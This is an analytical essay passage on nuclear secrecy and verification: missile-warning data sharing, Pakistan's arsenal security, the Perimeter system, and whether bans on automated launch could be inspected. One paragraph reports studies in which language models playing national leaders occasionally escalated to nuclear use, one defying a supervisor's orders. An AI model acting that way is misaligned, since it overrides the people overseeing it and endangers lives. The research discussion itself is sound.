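In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information about missile launches. Steinbruner, in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, explains that the United States had a selfish reason for the offer, since a Russian false alarm was a danger to Americans. American satellites and radars could confirm a large attack by two separate methods, so Russia could be fairly confident that the United States would not retaliate against an imaginary one. Russia had inherited an incomplete warning system and could not give the same assurance.

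NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia interrupted the talks in the spring of 1999. They resumed because of fears that computers storing only the last two digits of the year would fail when 1999 became 2000. On 13 September 1999, the US and Russian defence ministers agreed to open a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. The United States promised missile-warning data and real-time reports of other worrying events, such as airspace violations, according to Kozaryn (1999) in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*.

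Eighteen Russian officers worked with American counterparts at a joint missile centre in Colorado from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* describes the planned centre as being on the second floor of an office building just inside the base gates, with computer screens, a large video display and a secure telephone line to Russia. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. If the crew saw signs of a launch, they were to consult each other and then tell Moscow. If Russia's own warning system failed, officers in Russia could telephone the centre.

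The data came from NORAD, whose command post was nearby, under Cheyenne Mountain. The Russians saw what NORAD sent them but did not work in the command post or examine its sensors and software. The arrangement ended on schedule, and both sides reportedly enjoyed it. Officers from rival nuclear states had shared a warning room for four weeks without any known harm. But the new year brought no serious computer failures, so the arrangement never tested whether a Russian general facing an apparent attack would believe a reassuring call from Colorado.

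### The joint centre that never opened

On 4 June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to make the arrangement permanent by creating a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. It would occupy a renovated schoolhouse and cost $7 million, and the two governments hoped to finish it within a year, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

The agreement, in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), split the cost and management equally between the two countries. Each would report, in "near real time, if possible", the launches its own system detected, but only after processing the data and without naming the sensors.

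| What each side would report | How precisely | What the receiver would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | To the minute | The second of launch |
| Launch point | To one minute of latitude and longitude | The exact launcher, since a minute of latitude is nearly 2 km |
| Missile type | General class, such as intercontinental | The model |
| Direction | To the degree | The target, since one degree shifts the path sideways by about 100 km after 8,000 km of flight |
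| Impact area | Left for later agreement | Depends on that agreement |
| Number of missiles | "Single" or "multiple" | Whether "multiple" means two or two hundred |

Neither side would state its margins of error, so officers could not properly compare a report from the centre with their own data. Steinbruner writes that Russia would have received much the same information that the United States had long given its allies, and that American participants sincerely regarded this as a major gesture. Steinbruner doubted that it was enough, because the limits on what was shared protected the sensors from scrutiny but made the exchange less reassuring.

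An example with invented figures shows how much those limits could matter. Suppose Russian computers indicate an American attack, and Russian officers think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is real. The Americans at the centre report that they have launched nothing. They would always report this if there were no attack. If they could also falsify their data to support the same report in nine out of ten real attacks, the report would lower the Russian estimate only from 10 per cent to about 9. If shared sensor data meant that the deception would work in only one out of ten, the same report would lower the estimate to about 1 per cent.

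Raw data can also expose honest mistakes. During the Cold War, somebody at Cheyenne Mountain loaded a working computer with a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), the Americans discovered the error only when they looked at the raw satellite data. At the Moscow centre, an error in one side's processing would have reached the other side as an ordinary report, and the other side would have had nothing to check it against.

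Steinbruner wanted both countries to share the full output of their sensors and the algorithms that interpret it, so that each would know of any launch at the same moment and with the same precision. They could still keep the sensors' internal workings secret. He accepted that each would lose some ability to launch a surprise attack on the other, and argued that the United States would be safer for it. He also thought revealing the algorithms carried no meaningful risk, which is harder to accept given how useful they would be to anyone trying to fool a warning system.

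Russian experts suggested, as a compromise, that the two sides share all their data on launches from one area of common concern, such as Iran. But American sensors work the same way wherever they point, so detailed data about Iranian missiles would also reveal how well the United States could track Russian ones. Washington preferred to begin with limited data about all areas and add detail gradually.

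The project then stalled for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. The Bush administration took office in January 2001 and put the agreement under review, and the two governments argued over Russian taxes and who would pay for any damage. By June 2001 the building stood abandoned. A 2006 settlement of similar disputes over another project raised hopes of progress. But in April 2007 two Russian officials surprised American officials by saying that Moscow would not want to reveal sensitive details of its warning system if the United States based missile interceptors in Poland, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. Washington later offered near-real-time warning data at centres in Moscow or near Brussels, according to the National Academies, but no permanent centre opened.

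In 2000 the two governments agreed on how much to disclose, but they could not settle who would pay the taxes. Perhaps the data were too limited to be worth a political effort. Russia's 2007 complaint also suggests that an agreed level of disclosure may not last, since the same information looks more dangerous when the other side acquires new weapons.

### American help for Pakistan's arsenal

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that terrorists might get a Pakistani nuclear weapon. Over the next six years, according to Sanger and Broad, the Bush administration secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan prevent this. The money paid for training Pakistanis in the United States and for fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment to track nuclear material. It also went towards a training centre in Pakistan, which was far behind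 schedule in 2007.

Pakistan accepted the equipment but often would not show American officials where or how it was used. It did not want to reveal where its weapons were or how much new bomb material it was making. President Pervez Musharraf said that Pakistan allowed no "foreign intrusion" in its facilities. One former American official complained that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

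The administration also debated giving Pakistan permissive action links. Many government nuclear experts were in favour, but lawyers concluded that the transfer would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch" that could disable their warheads. Washington decided against sharing the locks, so nobody found out whether Pakistan would have accepted them, and Pakistan says it has developed its own.

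Pakistan's Foreign Office called the New York Times article distorted. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) quotes the Foreign Office as describing the cooperation as "rudimentary training and ideas", within red lines that protected Pakistan's control procedures. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, says American money paid for activities that included technical measures against unauthorised or accidental use. The accounts differ on the extent of the help, but none describes Americans working inside Pakistan's command system.

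The fear of a kill switch was reasonable even if no American ever thought of installing one. A lock has to be able to stop a warhead from working, and a buyer who cannot examine every chip cannot rule out a second, hidden way to trigger the lock. It was also reasonable to suspect that Washington wanted to find the weapons. The Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to seize them if Pakistan lost control (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, 2025). Such plans might be a sensible precaution for the United States, but they meant that a visitor's notes about a storage site could one day guide American troops to it.

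Pakistan seems to rely heavily on hiding and dispersing its weapons. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of its National Defence Complex, said in 2013 that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts, each in a different place. The Atlantic reported in 2011 that Pakistan sometimes moved nuclear weapons in ordinary vans, in normal traffic and with little visible protection, to hide them from American intelligence. Pakistan rejected the report. If the report was true, hiding the weapons from the United States made them easier for terrorists to steal, the danger the American money was meant to reduce.

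The programme had some value, because better fences and detectors work whether or not Americans see them in place. It shows that a state will accept equipment and training it can use out of sight, but that the donor can then confirm little about their use.

### The strikes near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Early on 10 May, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in the garrison city of Rawalpindi. The base is just over a mile from the military organisation that plans for the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a Reuters reconstruction published by BusinessWorld. A Pakistani official said the strike damaged roofs and a hangar. An Indian officer said it hit an operations command centre.

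An American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command authority, according to The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025). The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, adds that the strike on the air base reportedly looked like a possible signal that India intended this. Both accounts come from the same American report, so they count as one unnamed source.

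Pakistani officials gave conflicting accounts of how worried they were. That morning they told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the arsenal. About two and a half hours later, the defence minister said no such meeting was planned. The foreign minister later dismissed the international alarm. But Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said the military had 30 or 45 seconds to judge whether the missile that hit Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead, according to Outlook India's *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*. By comparison, an American president would have about six minutes to deliberate. Sanaullah's figure is a claim by a politician with reason to make India look reckless, not a measurement. The missile was a BrahMos, which Pakistan believes can carry a nuclear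 warhead and India says is conventional.

Other evidence suggests that the danger of nuclear use was lower than these statements imply. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, finds that India and Pakistan made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. The Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* concludes that none of their crises has included a signal truly meant to show preparation for nuclear use. Yet Clary also found that Pakistan was seriously vulnerable to Indian air attack, and he told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended. Tasleem's *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) adds that Pakistan had to worry that India would mistake a conventional missile for the start of a nuclear attack.

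The strikes give Pakistan a better reason to fear decapitation, but they don't show that American visitors would have made it more likely. India could find a large air base beside a well-known headquarters without an inspector's help. Pakistan refused to give the Americans a different kind of information, such as the location of its warheads, and the strikes probably made its generals more determined to keep that information secret. The strikes may also have made foreign locks less attractive, because the United States was pressing Pakistan to stop during the fighting, and a government that depended on American devices would have had to wonder what else Washington could do to restrain it.

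Secrecy may have added to the danger at Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base. The hills have long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme, and local videos appeared to show an explosion there. India's air force said it had not aimed at the site and did not know what was in it. Kristensen and colleagues think the explosion might have been unintentional. If so, India could have struck a nuclear site by accident because Pakistan had never said what was there. The two countries have exchanged lists of nuclear installations every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them, but the agreement covers only reactors and nuclear materials and does not protect command posts.

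Five days after the strikes, India's defence minister said that the International Atomic Energy Agency should supervise Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that he had revealed his "profound insecurity and frustration" (Kimball and Liang, 2025, *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*). Pakistan was unlikely to accept the proposal because India had just bombed bases around its nuclear headquarters.

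The army has since gained more control of the arsenal. In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to create a chief of defence forces, a post held by the army chief, Asim Munir. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) argues that this gives the army control over the use of nuclear weapons. If authority has become more concentrated, Pakistan has more to lose from the death of a single officer and more reason to hide his location.

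### Civilians read the American war plan

During the Cold War, the Pentagon's military planners refused to show the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) to civilian officials who worked in the same building and for the same president. The plan matched American nuclear weapons to targets. Civilians wrote general guidance for it, and officers at Strategic Air Command in Omaha, Nebraska, turned that guidance into a list of targets and weapons. The officers then briefed the civilians on the result without letting them study the details.

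Around 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney backed a proper review of the nuclear war plan, led by Franklin Miller, a civilian official in charge of nuclear policy. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes the review in *The Bomb* (2020), largely from interviews, and the political scientist Janne Nolan covers the same period in *An Elusive Consensus* (1999). By Kaplan's account, the reviewers found that the plan aimed almost 700 weapons at Moscow and its surroundings. They also found that it targeted the same military force several times over, for instance by attacking a tank army, the factory that built its tanks and the steelworks that supplied the factory.

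Much of the excess came from assumptions that a briefing would not have revealed. Suppose the guidance requires a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 1,000 targets. If one warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, two have a 91 per cent chance, and the plan needs 2,000 warheads. A cautious planner who assumes 0.5 needs four for each target, or 4,000 in all. These figures are invented, but the sociologist Lynn Eden documents a real case in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). American planners spent decades counting blast damage but leaving out fire damage, so they underestimated what each weapon would do, which made a larger arsenal seem necessary.

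Kaplan writes that the review roughly halved the number of weapons the plan required. General Lee Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, went through the targets himself and removed thousands. He later called the plan "the single most absurd and irresponsible document I had ever reviewed".

The planners' assumptions were wrong or excessive for years, while almost nobody outside Omaha could challenge them. Overlapping attacks could be defended as insurance, because a war would destroy many American weapons before they could be launched. The collapse of the Soviet alliance would also have removed many targets without any review, and most of what the public knows comes from people who were proud of what they had changed. But besides keeping the target list from the Soviet Union, secrecy protected Strategic Air Command's independence and its case for more weapons.

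The review supports giving cleared outsiders at home access to a war plan. Miller's team gained full access, found serious faults and published nothing at the time. The usual security argument, that information might reach an enemy, is a weak reason to exclude people whom the state already trusts with comparable secrets. Any additional reader could become a spy, as John Walker did, but a dozen reviewers are a small addition to the many officers who already handle such a plan. The review does not support showing the plan to foreigners, because a rival that knew the targets could move or defend them.

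### Accidents that nobody hears about

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a wider case against secrecy in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which uses declassified records and interviews to study accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. He found that nuclear organisations often learned badly from their mistakes, which challenged some scholars' argument that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they learn from them. Secrecy helped people hide errors that might damage their careers, helped commands keep reports to themselves, and helped officials later present near misses as proof that the safeguards worked.

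Two incidents from the Cuban missile crisis illustrate his argument. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal to launch nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer had to stop the aircraft on the runway. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida because the operators had confused a test tape with a real attack.

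Seventeen years after the New Jersey error, the training tape at Cheyenne Mountain caused a very similar one. The repetition suggests that the people running the warning system had not learned enough from 1962. It does not prove that secrecy was the cause, because people also repeat mistakes in industries that report every accident publicly.

The security argument against disclosure is that a detailed account of a false alarm would help an opponent create a convincing one, by revealing what the officers believed, how long they took to doubt it and which check exposed the error. That risk is a good reason to delay publication and leave out technical details, but not to keep one command's mistakes from another, because much of the learning has to happen between commands. Aviation offers a possible model, because American pilots can report their own errors confidentially to NASA, which removes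 their names and shares the lessons.

Some public disclosure also seems to have been safe. In October 1980 Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart published a report on the recent American false alarms. It disclosed that nearly 150 warnings in 18 months had been serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. The report explained the general causes without showing how to reproduce them. There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union used it, and it gave Congress grounds to demand repairs.

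### Yarynich's case for telling the rival

Sagan was mainly concerned with what a country's own people should know. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had spent his career on the command links of the Soviet missile forces, wanted rivals to tell each other more. In *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003), he argued that each nuclear state's survival depends on its rival's command system, yet it knows less about that system than about the rival's missiles. Planners who know little assume the worst and keep their own forces ready to fire. Yarynich wanted governments to exchange information about the principles of their command systems and their safeguards against unauthorised launch. He himself described the Soviet Perimeter system to Western readers.

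He also thought that openness could strengthen deterrence. If a state shows that it can still retaliate after losing its leaders, an attacker has less reason to kill them, and the state has less reason to launch on warning. In 2010 he, Bruce Blair, two retired Russian generals and the American physicist Matthew McKinzie published a joint model of nuclear war. They found that Russia and the United States could deter each other with far fewer weapons and without keeping them on alert. Their work showed that specialists from both countries could study such questions together without exchanging secrets about actual command posts.

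His case is weaker for states without strong command systems. If a government knows that a few well-placed strikes would stop its forces from responding, an honest description of its system would invite the attack it fears. Once all its rivals had described their systems, its silence would also hint at that weakness. Steinbruner expected Russia to worry less than the United States about exposing its warning system, because the Russian system's limitations were already well known. The Russian officials of 2007 said the opposite, and Pakistan's behaviour since 2001 is also evidence against his reasoning.

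Yarynich's proposal is therefore most convincing where it resembles what the United States did with its locks in 1962. A government can explain its safeguards in general terms. It can also share warning reports for a limited period, as in Colorado, provided nobody relies on them too heavily in a crisis. The experience with Pakistan does not support going further, by disclosing where weapons are or allowing foreign devices inside them.

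But a rival cannot check any of these explanations. Moscow could not see whether the American locks were switched on, and Western readers had to take Yarynich's word about Perimeter. A rival cannot detect a lie from a general description, though the description can correct an honest misunderstanding, which may be valuable in itself.

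## Why a limit on automation is hard to inspect

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a nuclear command system, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders and destroyed their main command post. The Soviets tested the system in 1984. Specialists still disagree about how much it could do without a person, although journalists often call it the "dead hand" and describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

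### How Perimeter worked

Podvig reconstructs the Soviet launch procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). In peacetime the equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the links that would carry the order. Because this command did not itself launch anything, they could send it even if they did not fully trust the warning. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation.

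The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to give the order if nobody above it could. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff (the top military headquarters) were lost. Perimeter could then launch command missiles, which broadcast the order to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

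Accounts differ most on the people in the reserve post. A passage posted on Daily Kos (2009), a community blog, describes three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground. It says they had the power to launch if three conditions on a checklist were met: the leaders had switched the system on, all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. A blog is a weak source, but these conditions match Podvig's.

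Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a much smaller role for the crew. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In his account, electronic devices detected the explosions and the break in communications, then assembled a launch order with unlock codes.

In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine and that people mistake Perimeter, a communication system, for one. His evidence is a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department in charge of military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which leaders would activate in a crisis. He would presumably not have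 complained if Perimeter, which had been tested a year earlier, already worked that way.

In his 2025 paper, Podvig concludes that the proposal never won enough support and that the Soviet command system never operated automatically. But he says it is unknown how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had.

Blair's and Podvig's accounts disagree less than they seem to. Blair was struck by how much would happen without people once there was an order, since the command missiles and then the nuclear missiles would fire without local crews. Podvig accepts that missiles could launch without their crews but thinks this has very little to do with whether a machine decides to retaliate. A few officers might have made the decision, with machines doing everything afterwards. Blair does not explain whether his "mechanical procedures" included a step the team could refuse. Belyakov's paper is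 better evidence of what existed in 1985 than recollections are, but it cannot show what Russia has built since.

### How the West learned about it

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, in what seemed an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a command missile that relayed a launch order to the second, which was in Kazakhstan. American sensors had followed a test of Perimeter from beginning to end, but they could not show whether anyone had made a decision during the test.

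The explanation came from individuals. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. Yarynich later described the system in his book, and the journalist David Hoffman wrote a history of it, *The Dead Hand*. Podvig writes that the Soviet government had never tried to explain the principles of its command procedures to the United States. He doubts that an explanation would have worked, because American officials were sceptical in 1982 when the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

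Less is known about Perimeter today. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said that it is functioning and "has even been improved". Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia’s Scariest Doomsday Weapon* points out that it is unclear what he meant by either statement. An improvement could be a better radio or a smaller crew. The Moscow Times (2020), covering President Putin's call for officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, repeated reports that Perimeter would launch missiles automatically. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* instead likens Perimeter to an American system that also broadcast orders from rockets and that a person had to decide to use.

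Russia may have little reason to clear up whether its launch decision is automated. An enemy who thinks that killing Russia's leaders might trigger an automatic launch has one more reason not to try. Belyakov seems to have understood this, because he added in brackets that the Soviet Union should tell its adversary about the automatic system. A state that has never automated its launch decision might therefore refuse to prove that it hasn't.

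### What an inspector would have had to see

To settle the question in the 1980s, an inspector would have had to enter the reserve post and find out whether its equipment could create and send a launch order without human action. The crew's written instructions would have mattered just as much. Officers who must launch once they have confirmed three conditions have much less control than officers who may wait, ask for more evidence or decide against retaliation.

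The inspector would also have needed the exact test for each condition, such as how long a silence had to last to count as a loss of contact. An attacker who knew these details could try to keep the post from acting, and someone who wanted a war could try to trigger the post. A government would be right to keep these details from almost everyone.

A visitor in peacetime would also have found the reserve post inactive whether or not it had an automatic setting, because the post had no authority to launch until the leaders sent the preliminary command. To check for that setting, the visitor would have had to return in a crisis, when the Soviet Union was least likely to let anyone in.

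Belyakov's paper is probably more informative than a tour of the bunker would have been, because it records something the leaders had not approved. But Podvig published it 21 years after Belyakov wrote it, far too late to help an inspector. And a government that expected foreigners to read its files could write them to give the impression it wanted.

### Five claims inside "a human decides"

A promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons contains at least five factual claims, and an inspector would have to check each one separately.

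A limit on automation could cover which software the command system contains. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code running on it, and that a determined state could disguise the purpose of that code fairly easily. Inspectors would therefore need the source code that programmers wrote, the version on the machine, and proof that the version on the machine came from that source code. They could then search the code for flaws long after the inspection and work out which sensor readings a warning program treats as an attack.

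An inspector also has to confirm that the software examined is the software that would run in a crisis. Armed forces keep some equipment settings in reserve for war so that an enemy cannot study them in peacetime, and a command system has backup posts that may run different versions of the software. The best evidence would come from watching a real alert, or a faithful rehearsal, at every post that might take over, but that would expose the alert procedures and the order of succession.

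Even if the approved program is running, an order might reach the weapons without going through the person. Perimeter's command missiles, for example, could send launch orders that bypassed the silo crews. To rule out such a route, inspectors would need a complete plan of the network and the details of what each missile accepts as a valid order. An attacker could use the same plan to decide which links to cut.

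Inspectors could not solve this problem by checking a sample. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. Suppose a state had 250 such systems, one contained a hidden route, and inspectors examined 25 at random. They would have a 10 per cent chance of picking the right system, and would still have to recognise the route. Sampling works much better for missiles, because a state has to hide many of them to gain much. If 25 of 250 silos held banned missiles, inspectors who visited 25 silos at random would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one.

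The person also needs enough time and good enough grounds to refuse. Inspectors would want to know how many minutes an officer or leader has in realistic exercises, what the screens show, whether anyone has ever refused, and what happened to officers who did. An opponent who saw such records would learn how fast an attack has to be and what kind of evidence convinces the staff.

The last claim is that the arrangement cannot change quickly. To check it, inspectors would have to learn who can alter a program or a permission, how long a change takes, and whether any hardware prevents it. The host would then be showing them how new software enters the system, which is the route an attacker would most want to use.

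### What a clean visit says about the next day

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If a future treaty allowed 18 one-day visits to a single command centre, inspectors would be there on about 5 per cent of days. The table assumes that they arrive on random days without warning and always recognise a violation. The last assumption is optimistic for violations in software.

| How long the violation lasts | Chance that at least one of 18 visits falls within it |
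|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% |
| 1 week | 30% |
| 30 days | 79% |
| 6 months | Over 99.9% |

Inspections on this scale would probably catch a state that had permanently removed the person from the decision, but would usually miss one that did so for a single dangerous day. If the state had 12 command posts instead of one, each would get an average of one and a half visits a year, so inspectors would be at any given post on 0.4 per cent of days.

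Suppose inspectors announce each visit a day ahead and the host needs three hours to restore the approved version. The chance of catching the violation then falls to zero in every row of the table, however long the violation lasts, unless the host is careless or leaves a record of the change.

A limit on missiles is much easier to inspect than a limit on automation. A state needs months to build a missile and has to move it from a factory to a base, and satellites can watch the move. The country's total will therefore be almost the same the day after inspectors count the missiles at a base. A few extra missiles also would not alter the balance between two large arsenals, whereas a change to one computer program might affect every weapon connected to it.

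Engineers might need years to write and test a new warning program, but they can do this work in an ordinary office, where no inspector has a right to go, and loading the finished program might take only hours. Changing a permission in an existing program could take minutes. Older equipment can be very slow to alter, but the current replacement of analogue equipment with digital will probably make software changes easier.

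A cautious government might hesitate to load an untested program in the middle of a crisis, since a mistake could destroy the country. This restraint is weaker if the automatic setting has been part of the system all along. Belyakov proposed such a system, which would stay off until a crisis, whether or not it had been tested in advance.

Permanent inspectors could monitor a command centre year-round, but they would have to be stationed inside it, because someone can change its software without anything leaving the building. American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile factories continuously from the gates, where they checked what came out.

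### When inspectors can see everything

Even if a state let inspectors in permanently and handed over all its code, they might be unable to say what a machine-learning system would do. Lin explains that people can, at least in principle, follow a conventional program from input to output, because a programmer wrote each instruction. A machine-learning system gets its rules from data during training and stores them as a vast set of numbers. An inspector could copy every number and still not find out what would make the system report an attack.

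Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with the INF Treaty in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors under that treaty could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and trained people from either side could repeat the measurement and agree on the result. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of AI models in terms people can understand, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The paper calls for more research, so it does not treat the problem as permanent.

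Inspectors could instead test the system's behaviour, but rare failures are hard to find this way. If a program wrongly reports an attack in one of every 10,000 situations, inspectors would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. The tests would also have to resemble a nuclear crisis, and nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Podvig writes that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, a probability too low to confirm by testing.

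Experiments with language models suggest that an inspector who ran only a handful of tests could easily miss rare but dangerous behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz describe a study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five models play national leaders in simulated crises. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, sometimes suddenly. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models and found cases where a model launched a nuclear strike in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and simulated leaders differ greatly from real command systems.

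Another difficulty is that people tend to trust a computer's conclusion more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst under time pressure, uncertainty and extreme stress, all of which a nuclear warning would bring. Lin imagines a chain in which software does everything from reading the sensors to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader is still a human "in the loop", but has no other information on which to base a refusal.

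An inspector could find a trained officer, a clear screen and a working button marked "reject", and still not know whether the officer would ever press it. The officer's past decisions would not settle this. If a program is right in 99 exercises out of 100, an officer who always agrees with it and an officer who catches every error would have records that differ in only one case. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to plant false alarms and see which ones the officers rejected, which would also show the inspectors which false alarms the officers believed.

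In the false alarm of 26 September 1983, the duty officer had useful grounds for refusal because he could check something besides the computer's conclusion. Soviet satellites reported several missiles launched from the United States. The officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation of the launch and then reported that the alarm was false. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but he was probably one safeguard among several, since by Podvig's description of the procedure, Soviet leaders would normally still have waited for explosions.

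Lin makes a related point about the American training tape of 1979. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. He argues that an AI system combining those data would almost certainly have reported an attack, and that somebody had to look beyond them to see the mistake. "Almost certainly" may be too strong, because the Americans found the error by looking at raw satellite data, and a program could make the same comparison if its designers had thought of it. A human's usefulness as a check depends on having a source of evidence that the program has not already processed.

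Inspectors could check whether an officer has a second source of information by tracing where each display gets its data. This would be easier to check than whether the officer thinks independently, but inspectors would also learn which second source an attacker would have to fake along with the first.

### Lin's doubts and a narrower ban

Lin thinks governments are very unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces, because verification would "remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections". He argues that satellites could generally detect the weapons that earlier treaties limited, but engineers develop AI indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. An inspector who gets inside then has to recognize disguised code.

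States would also have to give up potentially useful software in exchange for a promise they could not check. Lin advises each government to restrain its own use of AI, for instance by preferring tasks where mistakes do little harm and people have time to review the results.

His argument is convincing when applied to the limits he mainly discusses, which would stop states from using AI to improve a first strike. Software that finds submarines may look much like software for civilian ocean research, and no inspector could visit every computer that might run it. The argument is also convincing when applied to a general ban on AI in NC3, which would cover programs for warning, planning and intelligence that are not directly connected to a weapon.

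A ban on automatic launch alone would be a smaller undertaking. Shanahan considers the automation of launch authority well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". Verifying a ban is harder than writing one, but this narrow ban would also be easier to verify, because designers could put a physical step between the computers and the weapons, such as a key that only a person can turn. Inspectors could then examine that step without having to understand the AI that produced the warning, and disguised code would matter less if it could not turn the key.

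| What inspectors would check | Ban on automatic launch | General limit on AI in NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Only parts that can create, pass on or carry out a launch order | Every program used for warning, planning or advice |
| What runs in a crisis | Whether the physical step stays in place during an alert | Every wartime version and setting |
| Routes around the person | Every route by which an order can reach a weapon | The same routes, and every route by which AI can reach a decision-maker |
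| Time and grounds to refuse | Nothing, unless the treaty defines them | How far people depend on the software |
| Speed of change | Slow, if removing the step means rebuilding equipment | Hours or even minutes |

The narrow ban would be easier to check partly because it would forbid so little. It would still allow a system that gave a president six minutes to act on a single computer's recommendation, or one that required a bunker crew to launch after ticking three items on a checklist. If Podvig is right, Perimeter would also have complied. An inspector who confirmed this would have ruled out fully automatic launch, but would not have shown how much judgement the officers could use.

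That possibility is still worth removing. In 1985, Belyakov seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the launch decision, and some of the wargame teams that feared for their command systems considered something similar. Lin writes that no serious proposal of this kind has emerged, which may be true of current governments, but a government that feels threatened enough might consider it again.

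Lin's conclusion is therefore too broad if it covers the narrow ban, because with a physical step inspectors would not have to examine most of the code. They would still have to establish that no order could reach a weapon without passing through that step. To establish this fully, they would need access to the command links and launch equipment of every missile, submarine and bomber, which are among the secrets that nuclear states guard most closely.

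## Technical ways to prove a limit without opening the system

Since about 1990, arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds a genuine warhead, or at least weapons-grade plutonium, but must not learn how the warhead is made. The specialists' methods show how much a state can prove about a secret object, and some might work for command software.

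### Yes-or-no answers about plutonium

Managed access is inspection under limits agreed beforehand. The host covers sensitive equipment, restricts the inspectors' route and negotiates what they may examine. Britain and Norway rehearsed this with an imaginary warhead, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. The two teams toured the site and settled the scope of the inspection in December 2008, then carried it out in June 2009. The *NuDiVe 2022 documentation* describes a similar exercise held by experts from 11 countries in Jülich, Germany, in April 2022. Some of them played the staff of a fictional nuclear state.

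Covers and restricted routes protect secrets near the object, but they do not help when the inspector has to measure the object itself. An information barrier is a device that makes the measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed result. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* defines it as a device that must reveal nothing sensitive and whose result must be accurate. The host worries more about secrecy and the inspector more about accuracy.

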